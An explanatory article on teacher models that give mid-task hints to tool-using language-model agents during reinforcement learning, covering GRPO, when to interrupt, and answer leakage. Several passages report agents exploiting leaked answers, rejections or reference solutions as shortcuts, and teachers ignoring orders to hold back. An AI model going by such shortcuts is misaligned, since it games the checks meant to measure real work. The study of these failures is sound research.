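# Teacher models that give hints to language-model agents in the middle of a task, and the risk of giving away the answer

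## What a hint in the middle of a task is, and why anyone gives one

A language-model agent is a language model that works through a task by calling tools, such as a search engine or a command line, and reading the results. While it works, a second model (the teacher) can read along and add a message (the hint) to the agent's context, which is the text the agent reads before it writes more. The teacher may be a larger model or a copy of the agent with a different prompt.

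Researchers give such hints mostly during training, so that an agent can complete tasks it would otherwise fail and learn from those successes. Some tests also include hints (MINT, a 2023 benchmark, includes simulated feedback), and some products pair a working agent with an advisor model. In training, the teacher often has privileged information, which the agent won't have once deployed, such as the reference answer or a set of hidden tests. Researchers usually instruct the teacher to help without revealing this information. Answer leakage occurs when a hint reveals the answer, or enough for the agent to infer it without doing the work.

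### Turns, trajectories and 64 invoices

Du, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *PACT*, set out the usual scheme for an agent with tools. At each turn the agent writes some reasoning and then a tool call, which names a tool and fills in its arguments. The environment runs the call and returns an observation, which joins the context for the next turn. The process stops when the agent gives a final answer or hits a limit on turns. The full record of one attempt is a trajectory, and sampling one is a rollout:

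$$\tau = (u_1, a_1, o_1, \dots, u_T, a_T, o_T, y)$$

Here $u$ is reasoning, $a$ a tool call, $o$ an observation and $y$ the final answer. The agent writes everything except the observations.

Suppose an office has 64 invoices on file and one of them carries a wrong total. An agent with a search tool and a calculator must name it. The culprit is invoice 37, for six lamps at $48.50 and three shelves at $72.00. Those come to $507.00, but the printed total is $570.00, because somebody swapped two digits. The agent starts like this:

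1. It searches for all the invoices and gets back 64 numbers with their printed totals, without the lines that make up each total.
2. It reasons that a mistake would probably make a total look odd, picks the largest one and opens invoice 52: twelve chairs at $310, four desks at $845, delivery at $95, total $7,195.
3. It adds up the chairs and desks on the calculator, gets $7,100 and notes a gap of $95. It has left out the delivery charge.
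4. It searches for a corrected version of invoice 52, finds none, and concludes that nobody has caught the error yet.

The agent will answer "52" on the fifth turn. It had the tools for the job and can clearly multiply, but it made a wrong step early on and built on it.

Real agents fail this way too. In *Rollout-Time Intervention*, Chen, Ding and colleagues (2026) examined failed trajectories of tool-using agents and found that the agents repeatedly made a small early error at an important step, though they often had the knowledge and tools to finish. In a customer-support benchmark, for instance, the agent has to talk a customer through using a tool on the customer's side, but it mistakes the tool for one of its own and keeps trying to call it. Correcting the early decision was often enough for the rest of the attempt to go normally.

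A hint in the middle of a task lets the agent correct a mistake while it still has turns left. After turn 3, a teacher model could give the hint "Does your sum include every line of the invoice?" The agent would then add the $95, see that invoice 52 is fine, and have its remaining turns to look elsewhere.

Waiting to give a hint can also do harm. *MobileLLM-R2* (2026), which deals with small models that run on phones and similar devices, points out that once a tool call has produced an invalid observation, guidance on the agent's later words cannot restore the trajectory it would otherwise have had. The damage is mild in the invoice example, because the agent can search again, but it is worse if the agent has already deleted a file or emailed a customer.

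### One reward for the whole attempt

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, each attempt receives a reward, and training makes the behaviour in high-reward attempts more likely. When a task's result can be checked, the reward comes from a verifier, a program or model that checks whether the final result is right. For the invoices, the verifier compares the agent's answer with "37"; for a software task, it runs the tests. Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* describes the simplest scheme, which gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The Chinese company DeepSeek used it on mathematics and code. *Learning Agentic Policy from Action Guidance* (2026) uses the same reward for agents, so maximising the expected reward means maximising the success rate.

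The verifier scores the attempt as a whole. The agent that answers "52" gets a zero, which doesn't show that the error came in turn 2. Du and colleagues say a main difficulty in training agents over many turns is that the reward carries little information about which intermediate decision led to success or failure.

A reward also needs something to compare it with, because a 1 on an easy task is no news. Older methods trained a second model to predict how well an attempt ought to go. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which is about mathematics problems, introduced a cheaper way, Group Relative Policy Optimization or GRPO. The model makes several attempts at the same question, and the average reward of that group becomes the yardstick. For a group of $G$ attempts with rewards $R_1, \dots, R_G$, attempt $i$ gets the advantage

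$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}$$

where std is the standard deviation. Every token (word fragment) that the model wrote in that attempt gets the same advantage. A positive value makes those tokens more likely in future and a negative one makes them less likely.

If the agent tries the invoice task eight times and finds invoice 37 once, the average reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33. The successful attempt therefore gets an advantage of about +2.6, and each failure gets about −0.4. Training strongly reinforces what the agent did in the successful attempt and weakly discourages what it did in each of the other seven.

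If all eight fail, every reward is 0, the average is 0, and so every advantage is 0. Because each failure scores the same as the group's average, the rewards don't change the model, and the agent doesn't even learn what to avoid. *When Every Rollout Fails* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls this an all-fail group. The advantages are also all 0 when all eight succeed, but in that case the agent can already do the task.

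How often this happens depends on the success rate $p$. The chance that all eight attempts fail is $(1-p)^8$. Liao, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning*, give the chance that a group contains both successes and failures, and so teaches something, as $1-(1-p)^G-p^G$. For groups of eight:

| Success rate | All eight fail | All eight succeed | Mixed group |
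|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 85% | under 0.1% | 15% |
| 30% | 6% | under 0.1% | 94% |
| 50% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 99% |
| 95% | under 0.1% | 66% | 34% |

A hint that raises the agent's success rate from 2% to 30% therefore makes useful groups about six times as common, without changing the verifier or the training method.

An agent that picked an invoice at random would be right 1 time in 64, or 1.6% of the time, so a good part of the successes in the 2% row could be luck. GRPO would reinforce the lucky successes along with the rest, because the verifier checks only the final number.

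Rates like these occur in practice. Hou and colleagues trained software agents on 3,200 tasks, with a group of eight attempts at each task. Their starting model, a version of the small open-weight model Qwen3-8B, solved 0.5% of the 1,087 medium tasks and 0.2% of the 1,771 hard ones. These rates are low partly because the researchers had sorted the tasks with a trial run and counted as medium or hard only those that this model had failed. At a success rate of 0.5%, all eight attempts fail 96% of the time, and more often if the rate varies from task to task.

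Even so, plain GRPO with no outside help reached a success rate of 10.9% on the medium tasks and 6.4% on the hard ones. The agent learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail, but it may still solve that task later, since it gains skill from other tasks and may get lucky.

Some tasks stay out of reach throughout training. Liao and colleagues used GRPO to train three models on the same mathematics problems, without tools. Llama-3.2-3B never produced a correct attempt on 40.2% of the problems, compared with 10.3% for Qwen2.5-7B and 1.3% for Qwen3-4B. The share of problems wasted this way depends heavily on how strong the model already is.

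One way around this without a teacher is to drop the useless groups and draw other tasks, but Liao and colleagues note that this tilts training towards easy tasks. Another is to make more attempts. At a 2% success rate, 64 attempts give a 73% chance of at least one success. That may be practical for a short mathematics problem, but in the software tasks of Hou and colleagues, attempts by a somewhat newer model, Qwen3.5-9B, averaged 83.7 turns, so 64 attempts would take more than 5,000 turns for a single task.

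### Other kinds of help

Teo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistants Overassist*, formalize the mid-task hint, although their problems (code debugging, mathematics and brain teasers) involve no tools. The teacher reads a student model's reasoning piece by piece. After each piece, it either waits for the next one or intervenes with a message. Intervening inserts the message at that point and discards the student's original continuation, and the student then continues reasoning from the message. With an agent, the natural pieces are turns. The teacher's message responds to the agent's current attempt, and the agent still takes all the actions itself.

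A hint in the opening prompt lacks the first of these properties. Liao and colleagues have the model condense a reference solution into a short plan and attach it to the problem before the attempt begins. For the invoices, the plan might be "recompute each total from its lines". This is good advice, but nobody writing it could have known that the agent would forget a delivery charge.

A teacher can also critique an attempt after it ends, before the agent tries again. In *SocraticPO* (2026), the teacher reads a failed attempt and explains in words what went wrong. Seeing the whole attempt should make the failure easier to diagnose, but the agent has to finish the attempt before it gets help, which takes a long time when an attempt runs to 80 turns.

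One can also score each step, as *DeepSeekMath* did on mathematics problems under the name process supervision. A separate model scores every reasoning step, and the advantage of each token is the sum of the normalised scores from there on. This could mark turn 2 of the invoice search as poor, and the scores can differ between attempts even when all of them fail. But the scores go to the training algorithm, and the agent never sees them. An agent that always searches by size will keep doing so until the attempt ends, and the scores can only rank one such search above another.

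Finally, the teacher can take some of the actions itself. Hou and colleagues have a stronger model take a limited number of turns from a chosen point in a failed attempt, then return control to the agent. Chen and colleagues rewrite only the step that went wrong, and only when every attempt in the group has failed. In *Persistent Teacher Anchoring for Tool-Using Agents* (2026), the agent proposes every step and the teacher accepts or corrects it. *MobileLLM-R2* compares a teacher that supplies a single turn with one that finishes the attempt. In the invoice task, such a teacher would add the delivery charge itself. This leaves no hint in the context, but the agent then trains on actions that it did not choose and might rarely have taken.

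### Too little help and too much

Suppose the teacher interrupts after turn 3 to say "Check your work." The agent may well add up the chairs and desks again, get $7,100 again, and answer "52" with more confidence. The hint then leaves the success rate at around 2%.

Suppose the teacher writes "Look at invoice 37" instead. All eight attempts succeed, so every advantage is zero and the group is as useless for training as when all eight failed. Liao and colleagues conclude from their formula that a hint can be too strong as well as too weak, because a group is most likely to contain both successes and failures when the success rate is one half.

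A success rate of one half does not guarantee a good hint. Suppose the teacher writes "It is either 37 or 38" and the agent picks one without looking. The agent is right half the time, 99% of groups are mixed, and by the table above this is the best hint. GRPO then reinforces the lucky guesses and discourages the unlucky ones, and the agent learns nothing about checking a total. The formula measures whether there is a signal to learn from, but whether a success is worth reinforcing depends on what the agent did to earn the reward.

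Human tutors also face this problem. In 2007, researchers on tutoring software for schools used the term "assistance dilemma" for the question of how a tutor should balance giving help against withholding it so that the pupil learns the most. They considered the question fundamental and still open. VanLehn (2007) recounts a 1975 study in which Wood and Middleton watched young children learn to assemble a puzzle. The children learned most from tutors who adjusted their prompts to give just enough information for the child to move forward. Three tutors relied almost entirely on showing the child how to assemble the whole puzzle and then asking the child to repeat it, an approach that Wood and Middleton called "disastrous".

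Unlike a child, who can remember a hint the next day, an agent trained with GRPO keeps only the changes that the update makes to its weights. The update reinforces what the agent wrote with the hint in view, but the agent will have no hint when it is in use. Du and colleagues consider this mismatch a drawback of hint-based methods in general, so it applies even when a hint gives away none of the answer.

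Language models seem to give too much help when they decide for themselves how much to give. The teachers that Teo and colleagues tested tended to give complete solutions, while human participants in the same role gave targeted hints. On problems where a teacher stepped in, the student's accuracy rose by a net 20 percentage points, but the assisted episode did not reliably help it solve new problems that required the same skill. However, the student was not being trained and only had the earlier episode in its context, so the result concerns what a model can learn by reading. GRPO might do better or worse with the same hints.

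## Deciding when to interrupt

A teacher that reads along with an agent could step in at any turn, so whoever builds the system has to decide when it should. There are four common choices:

- **After every turn.** The teacher reads each new turn and either writes a hint or waits. This can catch a mistake soonest, but a second model has to run at every turn.
- **At fixed checkpoints.** A hint arrives at turn 4, say, whatever the agent is doing.
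- **When a program detects an error or a loop**, such as a failed tool call or the same call three times running.
- **When the agent is about to submit.** The teacher reads the final answer before it counts and can send it back.

In the invoice task, the agent leaves out a delivery charge and so wrongly treats invoice 52 as suspect. All its tool calls work and it never repeats one, so an error detector would not trigger. A check at submission would catch the wrong answer, but only after the agent had wasted turn 4 on a search. A checkpoint after turn 3 would be ideal, but nobody could have known that in advance.

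### Repair, damage and cost

Interrupting an agent can turn a failing attempt into a success, but it can also cause a failure in an attempt that would have succeeded. *The Intervention Paradox* (Vasudev, Russak and colleagues, 2026) combines both effects in a formula that compares the same tasks run with and without interruptions. If $p$ is the share of attempts that fail without interruptions, $r$ the share of those failures that interruptions turn into successes, and $d$ the share of successes that they turn into failures, then interruptions change the success rate by $pr-(1-p)d$.

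An interruption also costs something, in computing time and extra turns. If $c$ is that cost, in the same units as success, a teacher should interrupt when

$$p\,r > (1-p)\,d + c, \qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad p > \frac{d+c}{r+d}$$

Interrupting is worthwhile only if the chance of failure times the expected repair ($r$) exceeds the chance of success times the expected damage ($d$), plus a penalty for interrupting. Vasudev and colleagues leave out the penalty, so their threshold for the chance of failure is $d/(r+d)$.

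In a test on agents with tools, a small critic model estimated the chance of failure at each step and intervened when it exceeded 60%. In one version, the critic added a warning that the attempt would probably fail. Given one step from a failing attempt and one from a successful attempt, it rated the step from the failing attempt as riskier 94% of the time. Even so, on questions that require combining facts from several documents, the warnings cut the success rate of one agent, MiniMax-M2.1, from 64% to 35%, and that of another, Qwen-3-8B, from 57% to 51%.

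Nearly all the damage came from interruptions at the first two steps, in attempts where the agent would otherwise have succeeded right away. The agent often dropped a correct answer and began searching needlessly, which triggered more interruptions. Vasudev and colleagues also tested a version that undoes the agent's last action. In that version, Qwen-3-8B succeeded 53% of the time under a simple rule of interrupting only after step 5, about the same as the 51% to 54% it reached with the critic. Both results were below the 57% it reached alone.

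Interruptions did better on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, because the agents failed most of the time and had few successes to damage. In a pilot with 50 tasks, Qwen-3-8B failed 89% of the time, and interruptions repaired about 12% of failures and damaged about 56% of successes. At those rates, interrupting helps when the agent fails more than 0.56/(0.12 + 0.56), or 82%, of the time, so it should help here. On the full set of 202 tasks, interruptions raised the success rate from 5.8% to 8.6%. However, only about five of the 50 pilot tasks succeeded in each run without help, so the damage rate is based on very few cases.

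The warnings didn't tell the agent what it had done wrong, which may be why they fixed so little. Replacing them with specific explanations written by the agent's own model had mixed results. On the document questions, Qwen-3-8B's score rose from 50% to 54%, while MiniMax-M2.1's fell from 37% to 25%.

A teacher in the middle of an attempt needs $p$, $r$ and $d$ for that attempt, and a good estimate of $p$ alone is not enough. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Calibration Is Not Control*. They replayed agents on ALFWorld to a chosen point and, from there, tried letting the agent continue, handing the task to an expert, and quitting. Where the predicted chance of failure was above 70%, handing over was best in 46% of cases and quitting in 48%. The two kinds of case had similar failure scores, but an expert could rescue only the first kind. Correcting the scores to match real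 failure rates did not help, because it left the cases in the same order.

Zhang and colleagues then trained a controller on the outcomes of such replays and compared it with one that reacted to the chance of failure. On 300 new tasks, the trained controller called in a stronger model in 35% of attempts, compared with 48% for the other controller. Its success rate was also higher, at 45% compared with 37%. When the stronger model took over in every attempt, 40% succeeded. The stronger model finished the task itself, so these rates are weak evidence about the effect of hints. But if their environment allows replays, researchers can measure that effect the same way. They can return the agent to turn 3 many times, continue with and without the hint, and count the successes.

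### The invoice agent at turn 2 and turn 3

Suppose an agent somewhat better than the earlier one finds the faulty invoice in 40% of its attempts, and that we subtract 0.05 for each interruption, so twenty hints cancel out one success. All the figures here are invented.

| | After turn 2 | After turn 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of failure, $p$ | 0.60 | 0.98 |
| Share of failures repaired, $r$ | 0.15 | 0.30 |
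| Share of successes damaged, $d$ | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Expected repair, $pr$ | 0.09 | 0.29 |
| Expected damage plus cost, $(1-p)d+c$ | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| Decision | wait | interrupt |

After turn 2, the agent has opened invoice 52 because it has the largest total. This is an unpromising start, but the agent may still add up the lines correctly and move on. The teacher can't predict the mistake, so it can offer only general advice, which would save few attempts from failing and might make the agent abandon a check halfway through.

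After turn 3, the agent has left out the charge and will almost certainly answer "52". The teacher can now ask about the missing line, which addresses the mistake the agent actually made. The hint is also unlikely to spoil a correct answer, because the agent had almost no chance of reaching one without help.

The rule compares interrupting now with never interrupting. A teacher that can also interrupt later has another reason to wait at turn 2, because the next turn will show whether the agent adds up correctly. Waiting does little harm here, but if turn 3 were a payment that the agent could not undo, the teacher would have to act on weaker evidence.

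### Teachers that step in almost at once

Language models tend to step in very early when they choose the moment themselves. Teo and colleagues found this using INT-Bench, their benchmark of 1,500 problems split equally between code debugging, mathematics and brain teasers. The student model, Qwen2.5-7B, first attempts each problem alone and gets 43% right. A teacher model, which has the reference solution from the start, then reads the student's reasoning 50 characters at a time and can intervene only once. The teachers were GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek-V3.2.

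The teachers intervened in 90% of episodes, on average 18% of the way through the student's reasoning. On the debugging problems, GPT-5.2 intervened every time, nearly always after the first 50 characters, which is less than a line of text. When the researchers showed it 300 characters at a time, it intervened after the first 300. Telling it to intervene only if truly necessary made no difference. Gemini 3 Flash intervened less often, at least in mathematics, where it did so in 37% of episodes and in only 13% of those the student would have got right without help.

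In a second condition, the teachers saw the whole attempt and whether it was correct before choosing if and where to step in. They intervened in 54% of episodes, on average 56% of the way through, and left nearly all the correct attempts alone. So these models can hold back when they know that the agent will succeed. A training system could give a teacher this knowledge by letting the agent finish and then rewinding to the turn the teacher chose, if it can restore the environment to that point.

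In the first condition, 25.5% of the episodes that teachers interrupted went from wrong to right, and 5.4% went from right to wrong. In the second condition, only 1.2% went from right to wrong.

If 57% of the interrupted attempts were going to fail, as in the benchmark as a whole, the hints repaired about 45% of failures and damaged about 13% of successes. Leaving out the cost, this puts the rule's threshold at about 22%. A teacher meant only to improve the present answer should therefore interrupt most of the time, even if it cannot predict how the attempt will end. But the repair rate includes answers that the student took straight from the hint. Those successes are worth little in training, so the case for interrupting early is much weaker there.

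People waited longer than the models before intervening. Teo and colleagues asked 25 participants to act as teachers on 30 of the brain teasers, with the same student reasoning and reference solutions. The participants intervened in 74% of episodes, on average 74% of the way through, while the models intervened in 94% of episodes on the same teasers, 24% of the way through. The participants still interrupted 37% of the attempts that would have succeeded, compared with 72% for the models.

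Human judgments about when to interrupt may not be a good standard for teacher models to copy. Modgil (2026), in *The Saturation Trap and the Subjectivity of Intervention Timing*, gave three annotators the same instructions and the same record of a coding agent fixing a bug in 56 actions. They marked 8, 6 and 15 actions as moments to interrupt, and no action was marked by all three. Their agreement was barely above chance, at 0.047 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The evidence is weak because it comes from a single attempt, but it favours judging an interruption by its effect over asking people whether the moment looks right.

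### Fixed checkpoints in tool use

The students in INT-Bench used no tools, so a teacher could cut off their reasoning at any character and lose only text. When an agent uses tools, interrupting one turn earlier or later can matter a good deal.

Polezhaev, Liskavets and colleagues (2026), in *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes*, trained a critic to advise agents that answer questions by searching a set of 20 passages. In one test, the critic gave advice once per attempt, always at the same step. The success rates varied widely:

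| Agent | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 22.1% | 17.8% | 30.9% | 33.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 36.4% | 35.4% | 41.5% | 36.4% |

Moving the advice from step 3 to step 4 raised the smaller agent's success rate by 13 points. The same agent reached 21.6% with no advice in the main experiment, so advice at step 3 may have been worse than none, although the two sets of runs may differ in other ways. A second critic, trained slightly differently, also produced the dip at step 3. The larger agent did best with advice at step 4 and the smaller one at step 5, so the best time to give advice may depend on the model.

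Polezhaev and colleagues could explain some of these effects. In simulated airline customer service, advice at step 2 could stop the agent from pursuing the wrong database entry, but by step 3 the agent might already have committed to that entry. Other differences were harder to explain from the trajectories. In their main tests, the researchers had the agent itself ask for advice, partly to avoid choosing a step in advance.

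### A coach that can refuse the answer

Zhuo and Liu (2026), in *Projecting the Emerging Mindset of SWE Agent*, combined a check after every turn with a check at submission. Their agent explores the code of a real software project and writes an account of it, such as how a certain feature works. It doesn't change the code or run tests. After each turn, a panel of judge models reads the trajectory so far and writes a diagnosis, and a coach then makes one of three decisions:

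- PASS: the agent gets the result of its tool call and nothing else.
- HINT: the coach adds advice to the result.
- REJECT: the agent has tried to submit its conclusion, and the coach sends it back with a message about what is wrong. The attempt continues.

The researchers ran the coach on 24 attempts by GPT-4.1 and compared them with attempts by the same model alone. The coached agent took 2.5 times as many turns, opened 3.4 times as many files and needed 3.2 times as long, but its conclusions were worse. Judge models scored, from 0 to 1, how well evidence from the code supported each conclusion. Most uncoached attempts scored between 0.85 and 0.95, while the median with the coach was about 0.68.

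Judging by the trajectories, the coached agent behaved much as usual for about as long as an uncoached attempt would have lasted. In the extra turns after that, it read less code and spent much of its time submitting conclusions, which the coach rejected. On one project, some attempts ran to the limit of 100 turns.

There are several possible reasons for the harm. The uncoached conclusions already scored well for evidence, so coaching had more to damage than to repair. Zhuo and Liu also suggest that merging several judges' criticisms into one message can lose the most useful one. They did not test hints without rejections, so either the hints or the rejections may have caused the harm. The task has no tests to pass, so the result depends on the judgments of language models.

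Rejection has another weakness when the teacher knows the answer. If the teacher rejects "52" in the invoice task, the agent learns that 52 is wrong. An agent with unlimited submissions could find the correct invoice, 37, by trying every number without checking any totals.

### Waiting for an error

A program can watch for trouble using less computation than a second model, but it needs a sensible trigger. Modgil also tested a monitor that added up signs of frustration in a coding agent's record and raised an alarm when the total passed a fixed level. Across five attempts, it raised an alarm on 39% to 83% of actions. Modgil first attributed this to the agents' failure to recover, but later published a correction explaining that the monitor could not register recovery, so its score could only rise. A counter of failed calls would have the same fault if it never reset after a success.

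*SEAL* (Hu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) ties its hints to the results of the agent's tool calls. In one example, a user asks for the price of a flight from Rivermist to Stonebrook. The agent guesses the airport codes when it should have looked them up first. The tool returns a message that no route is available, and the agent tells the user that there is no direct flight.

SEAL applies fixed rules to the record of each training attempt and gives every turn a label. The labels include making a call when none was needed, failing to make a necessary one, and leaving the system in the wrong state. Some of these checks use the reference solution. The labels then affect training in two ways:

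1. They select the help for later rounds. When a tool returns an error, the agent also gets a message from a fixed template on how to recover from that kind of error, such as to resolve the stated prerequisite before trying again. More general reminders address the mistakes that were common in the previous round. The templates never include the reference calls or the answer.
2. They change how much each attempt counts in the GRPO update. Failures with a clear cause and an obvious remedy count for more.

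The researchers removed all this help for testing. They trained on 400 tasks from BFCL V3, a benchmark of tool use over several turns, and tested on 400 others. These are the unaided success rates:

| Model | Before training | Plain reinforcement learning | SEAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 5.75% | 9.25% | 14.00% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 14.00% | 30.75% | 40.25% |
| ToolACE-2 (8B) | 32.00% | 38.50% | 46.75% |

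Some of the improvement carried over to tools that were not in the models' training. On the customer-service tasks of τ²-bench, Qwen2.5-7B's score rose from 16.1% to 20.8%, compared with 17.2% after plain reinforcement learning. The help added only about 7% to the time for a typical training step because it needs no teacher model.

It is less clear whether matching the hints to the agent's current mistakes helped. Hu and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B with hints that did not adapt and equal weight for every attempt, and it scored 34.75%. Adapting the hints alone gave 34.50%, reweighting the attempts alone gave 35.50%, and doing both gave 40.25%. Their explanation is that reweighting does nothing for a group of attempts that all fail, while adapted hints can help some of those attempts succeed. That is plausible, but they trained each version only once, and with 400 test tasks each score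 has a standard error of about 2.4 points. The experiment supports giving hints during training more strongly than it supports adapting them to the agent's latest errors.

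## Choosing what the teacher knows and what it may say

A hint can only be as good as the teacher's diagnosis, which depends on the information in the teacher's prompt. But a teacher with more information can also give more away. The system's designer therefore has to choose what to include in the prompt and what rules the hints must follow.

### What the teacher may see

| The teacher sees | What this adds to the diagnosis | What it puts at risk |
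|---|---|---|
| The attempt alone | Slips visible in the record, such as a line missing from a sum | The teacher has no secret to leak, but it may miss the mistake or "correct" something that was right |
| Tool errors | Which call failed, and often why | Little, because the agent sees the same messages |
| The verifier's verdict | That the answer is wrong, however good the reasoning looks | The agent may find the answer by elimination |
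| Output of hidden tests | Which cases fail, and what the program should have returned | The agent may write code that handles only those cases |
| A reference solution | A correct route to compare with the agent's | The agent may copy steps from it, or abandon another route that would have worked |
| The answer alone | A target to check against, without the route | The teacher can reveal it in a word, or work backwards from it instead of reading the attempt |

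In the invoice task, the attempt alone shows that the agent forgot the delivery charge on invoice 52. The right answer, 37, shows that 52 is wrong but not why the agent chose it.

*One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026) reviews methods in which a model learns from a copy of itself that has extra information, and ranks that information by how far it presupposes the solution. A worked solution is the riskiest, because the student may memorise it. A plan gives the steps without the values, and a rubric lists what a good answer needs without prescribing how to reach it.

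Agents with tools copy solutions when they can. In *Predicting Privileged Information Effectiveness for On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026), models attempted the household tasks of ALFWorld with a full list of the correct actions in view. Between 71% and 89% of the actions they took appeared word for word in the list. When the hint also included the observations, a small model sometimes began with the final action, as if the task were nearly done. Those attempts succeeded 7 to 11 percentage points less often than its other attempts at the same tasks. In one customer-service task, a hint led the same model to report a result without making any tool calls. When the hint left out the reasoning, the model looked up the order, made the exchange and succeeded.

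It is less clear how much the answer helps a teacher find the mistake. For *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025), three experts marked the decisive error in records of failed attempts by teams of tool-using agents. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, then looked for the same error, reading each record one step at a time. On records of at most ten steps, it found the error 25.5% of the time when it knew the right answer and 15.3% when it didn't. Picking a step at random would succeed 19.1% of the time. On records from another system, many of them much longer, GPT-4o did slightly worse with the answer (7.0%) than without it (8.8%).

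Cupiał, Pobłocki and colleagues (2026), in *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?*, measured the effect on the student instead. Their problems involve no tools. A student model gets up to ten attempts, and after each failure a teacher model gives feedback, under orders not to state the answer. The researchers paired four Gemma 4 models in every combination and varied what the teacher knew. The scores are the share of problems solved so far, averaged over the ten attempts:

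| Problems | Extra information for the teacher | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language puzzles | Answer | 15.1% | 33.1% |
| Grid puzzles | Answer | 30.3% | 32.8% |
| Olympiad mathematics | Answer | 42.8% | 47.5% |
| Olympiad mathematics | Full solution | 42.8% | 47.1% |
| Competitive programming | Reference program | 54.7% | 55.6% |

Giving the teachers the answer helped a great deal on the language puzzles, probably because the teachers could not solve them either. In mathematics, the full solution helped no more than the answer alone. In programming, the reference program added little, perhaps because the teacher already saw how many tests had failed and details of the first failure.

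These scores include successes with help, so a teacher that leaks the answer would also raise them. This is one reason Cupiał and colleagues treat the results with privileged information as upper bounds.

### Telling the teacher the answer during training

Training shows whether the student learns anything that lasts once the teacher is gone. In *SocraticPO*, the student is Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which answers four-option questions in chemistry, physics, biology and materials science without tools. It first answers alone. If it is wrong, a teacher reads the attempt and writes short guidance, and the student tries once more. A correct second answer earns a smaller reward than a correct first one.

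One question asked which of four materials was most favourable for stability, given their densities and ionisation energies. The student chose C after mistaking another material's density for C's. The teacher pointed out the misreading and told the student to check the densities again and reconsider the trend. The student then chose B, which was correct.

The researchers tried two teachers, a copy of the student's own model and the larger Qwen3.5-27B. These are the student's average scores on test questions:

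| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 54.8% |
| Reinforcement learning without a teacher | 73.9% |
| A fixed request to try again after a wrong answer | 70.6% |
| Guidance from a copy of the student's model | 75.0% |
| Guidance from Qwen3.5-27B | 76.2% |

The request to try again revealed only the verifier's verdict, and it did worse than allowing no second attempt. This is possibly because the verdict rules out an option, so a blind second guess is right one time in three.

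The researchers also compared teachers that had the correct answer with teachers that did not. Having the answer lowered the student's performance in most cases, even though the teachers had orders not to reveal it. The researchers suggest two explanations:

- **Leaks.** The teacher may still give hints that are specific to the solution. How often this happens depends on how well it follows instructions.
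- **Reverse-engineering.** The teacher may stop diagnosing the student's reasoning and construct a hint backwards from the known answer.

In both cases the student could learn a shortcut instead of a correction. The exception was chemistry, where a student taught by a copy of its own model did better when the teacher had the answer. (The text calls this model Qwen3-8B-Instruct, probably a mistake, since the student and its copy are Qwen3-4B-Instruct everywhere else.) The researchers conclude that the answer can improve guidance if the teacher uses it to diagnose the error and does not reveal it to the student.

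The exception fits poorly with the first explanation, because a small model would presumably leak the answer more often than a large one. Perhaps the small teacher gained more from seeing the answer because it was less able to find the errors on its own, as with the language puzzles. The researchers did not count how many hints leaked the answer, so the experiment cannot separate the two explanations. The test sets are also small, from 50 questions in biology to 210 in chemistry.

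The results of *SocraticPO* are compatible with those of Cupiał and colleagues. A hint that gives away option B makes the next attempt succeed, which raises a score that counts successes with help, but it doesn't improve the student's performance on the next exam.

### One short sentence, or no hint

Some researchers give the teacher much stricter orders than a general request not to reveal the answer. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *OpenClaw-RL*, train agents on what comes back after each turn, such as a tool result or a user's reply. A model reads the turn and its result, and decides whether the result shows how the agent could have done better. If so, it writes a hint. For agents with tools, the hint must follow these rules:

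- It is one short sentence.
- It does not quote, paraphrase or refer to what the agent wrote.
- It does not reveal the tool result, including any numbers, code or values that appear only there.
- It contains no reasoning, calculation or worked example.
- It points to the single idea or step that the agent most likely missed.
- It stays abstract and free of specifics.

If the model can't meet these rules, it must write no hint at all.

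The acting agent never sees the hint. The system adds it to the prompt of a scoring copy of the model, which rates the tokens that the agent has already written. In the simplest version, if $s$ is the agent's context, $h$ the hint and $y_i$ the agent's $i$-th token, that token gets the advantage

$$A_i = \log \pi(y_i \mid s, h, y_{<i}) - \log \pi(y_i \mid s, y_{<i})$$

This value is positive if the hint makes the token more likely and negative if the hint makes it less likely. Suppose the hint is "An invoice total includes every line." The scoring copy would then assign a lower probability to the agent adding up only the chairs and desks, and training would discourage that step. The current attempt does not change. Wang and colleagues use a version that compares the four most likely tokens at each position and combines the result with an ordinary reward.

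A hint that leaks the answer can do harm even here. If it contained "37", the scoring copy would favour going straight to that number, and the agent would learn to do so without checking anything. *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* (2026) reports some evidence of this problem in multi-turn tool use. The researchers searched a model's messages for words such as "hint" and "secret" while it trained with privileged information in view. These words became more common as training went on, whatever the information was. They were most common when the model had the correct tool calls and started out rarer when it had hints it had written itself. Penalising the words made them only slightly less common. The search would miss a model that used the information without mentioning it.

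Wang and colleagues use different rules for other tasks. For personal assistants, a hint should be concrete and may be up to three sentences long. For mathematics without tools, the hint writer sees the correct answer, marked as private. Wang and colleagues don't report a comparison between the strict and the loose rules, so their results don't show which rules matter.

The system writes three hints and picks the one that makes the scoring copy's most likely tokens overlap most with the agent's. In a test where language models played the users of a personal assistant, the agent learned their preferences after an average of 12.5 conversations, compared with 16.1 when the system picked a hint at random. The preferences were things like a friendly tone or a longer reply, so the test had no answer for a hint to give away.

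*ToolOPD* (2026) sets similar rules for tool use. A model reads a whole attempt and its outcome, then writes one reusable strategy of at most 50 words, with a name and a condition for when it applies. It must not write a replacement attempt. Again, only a scoring model is given the strategy.

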